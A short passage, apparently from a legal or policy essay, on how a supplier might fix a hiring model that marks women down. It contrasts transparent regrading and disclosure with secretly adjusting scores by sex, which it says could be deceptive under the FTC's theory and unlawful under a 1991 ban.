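A company could meet several of these requirements with the same repair. Suppose a supplier finds that its hiring model marks women down. The supplier has independent assessors regrade the old applications against the needs of the job, retrains the model on the new grades and tells employers what it changed. Employers get a tool that better serves their purpose and stronger evidence that it is job related. If the supplier instead secretly added points to every woman's score until the pass rates were equal, it could be deceiving employers under the FTC's theory, and an employer that used the scores could be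 breaking the 1991 ban on adjusting test results by sex.
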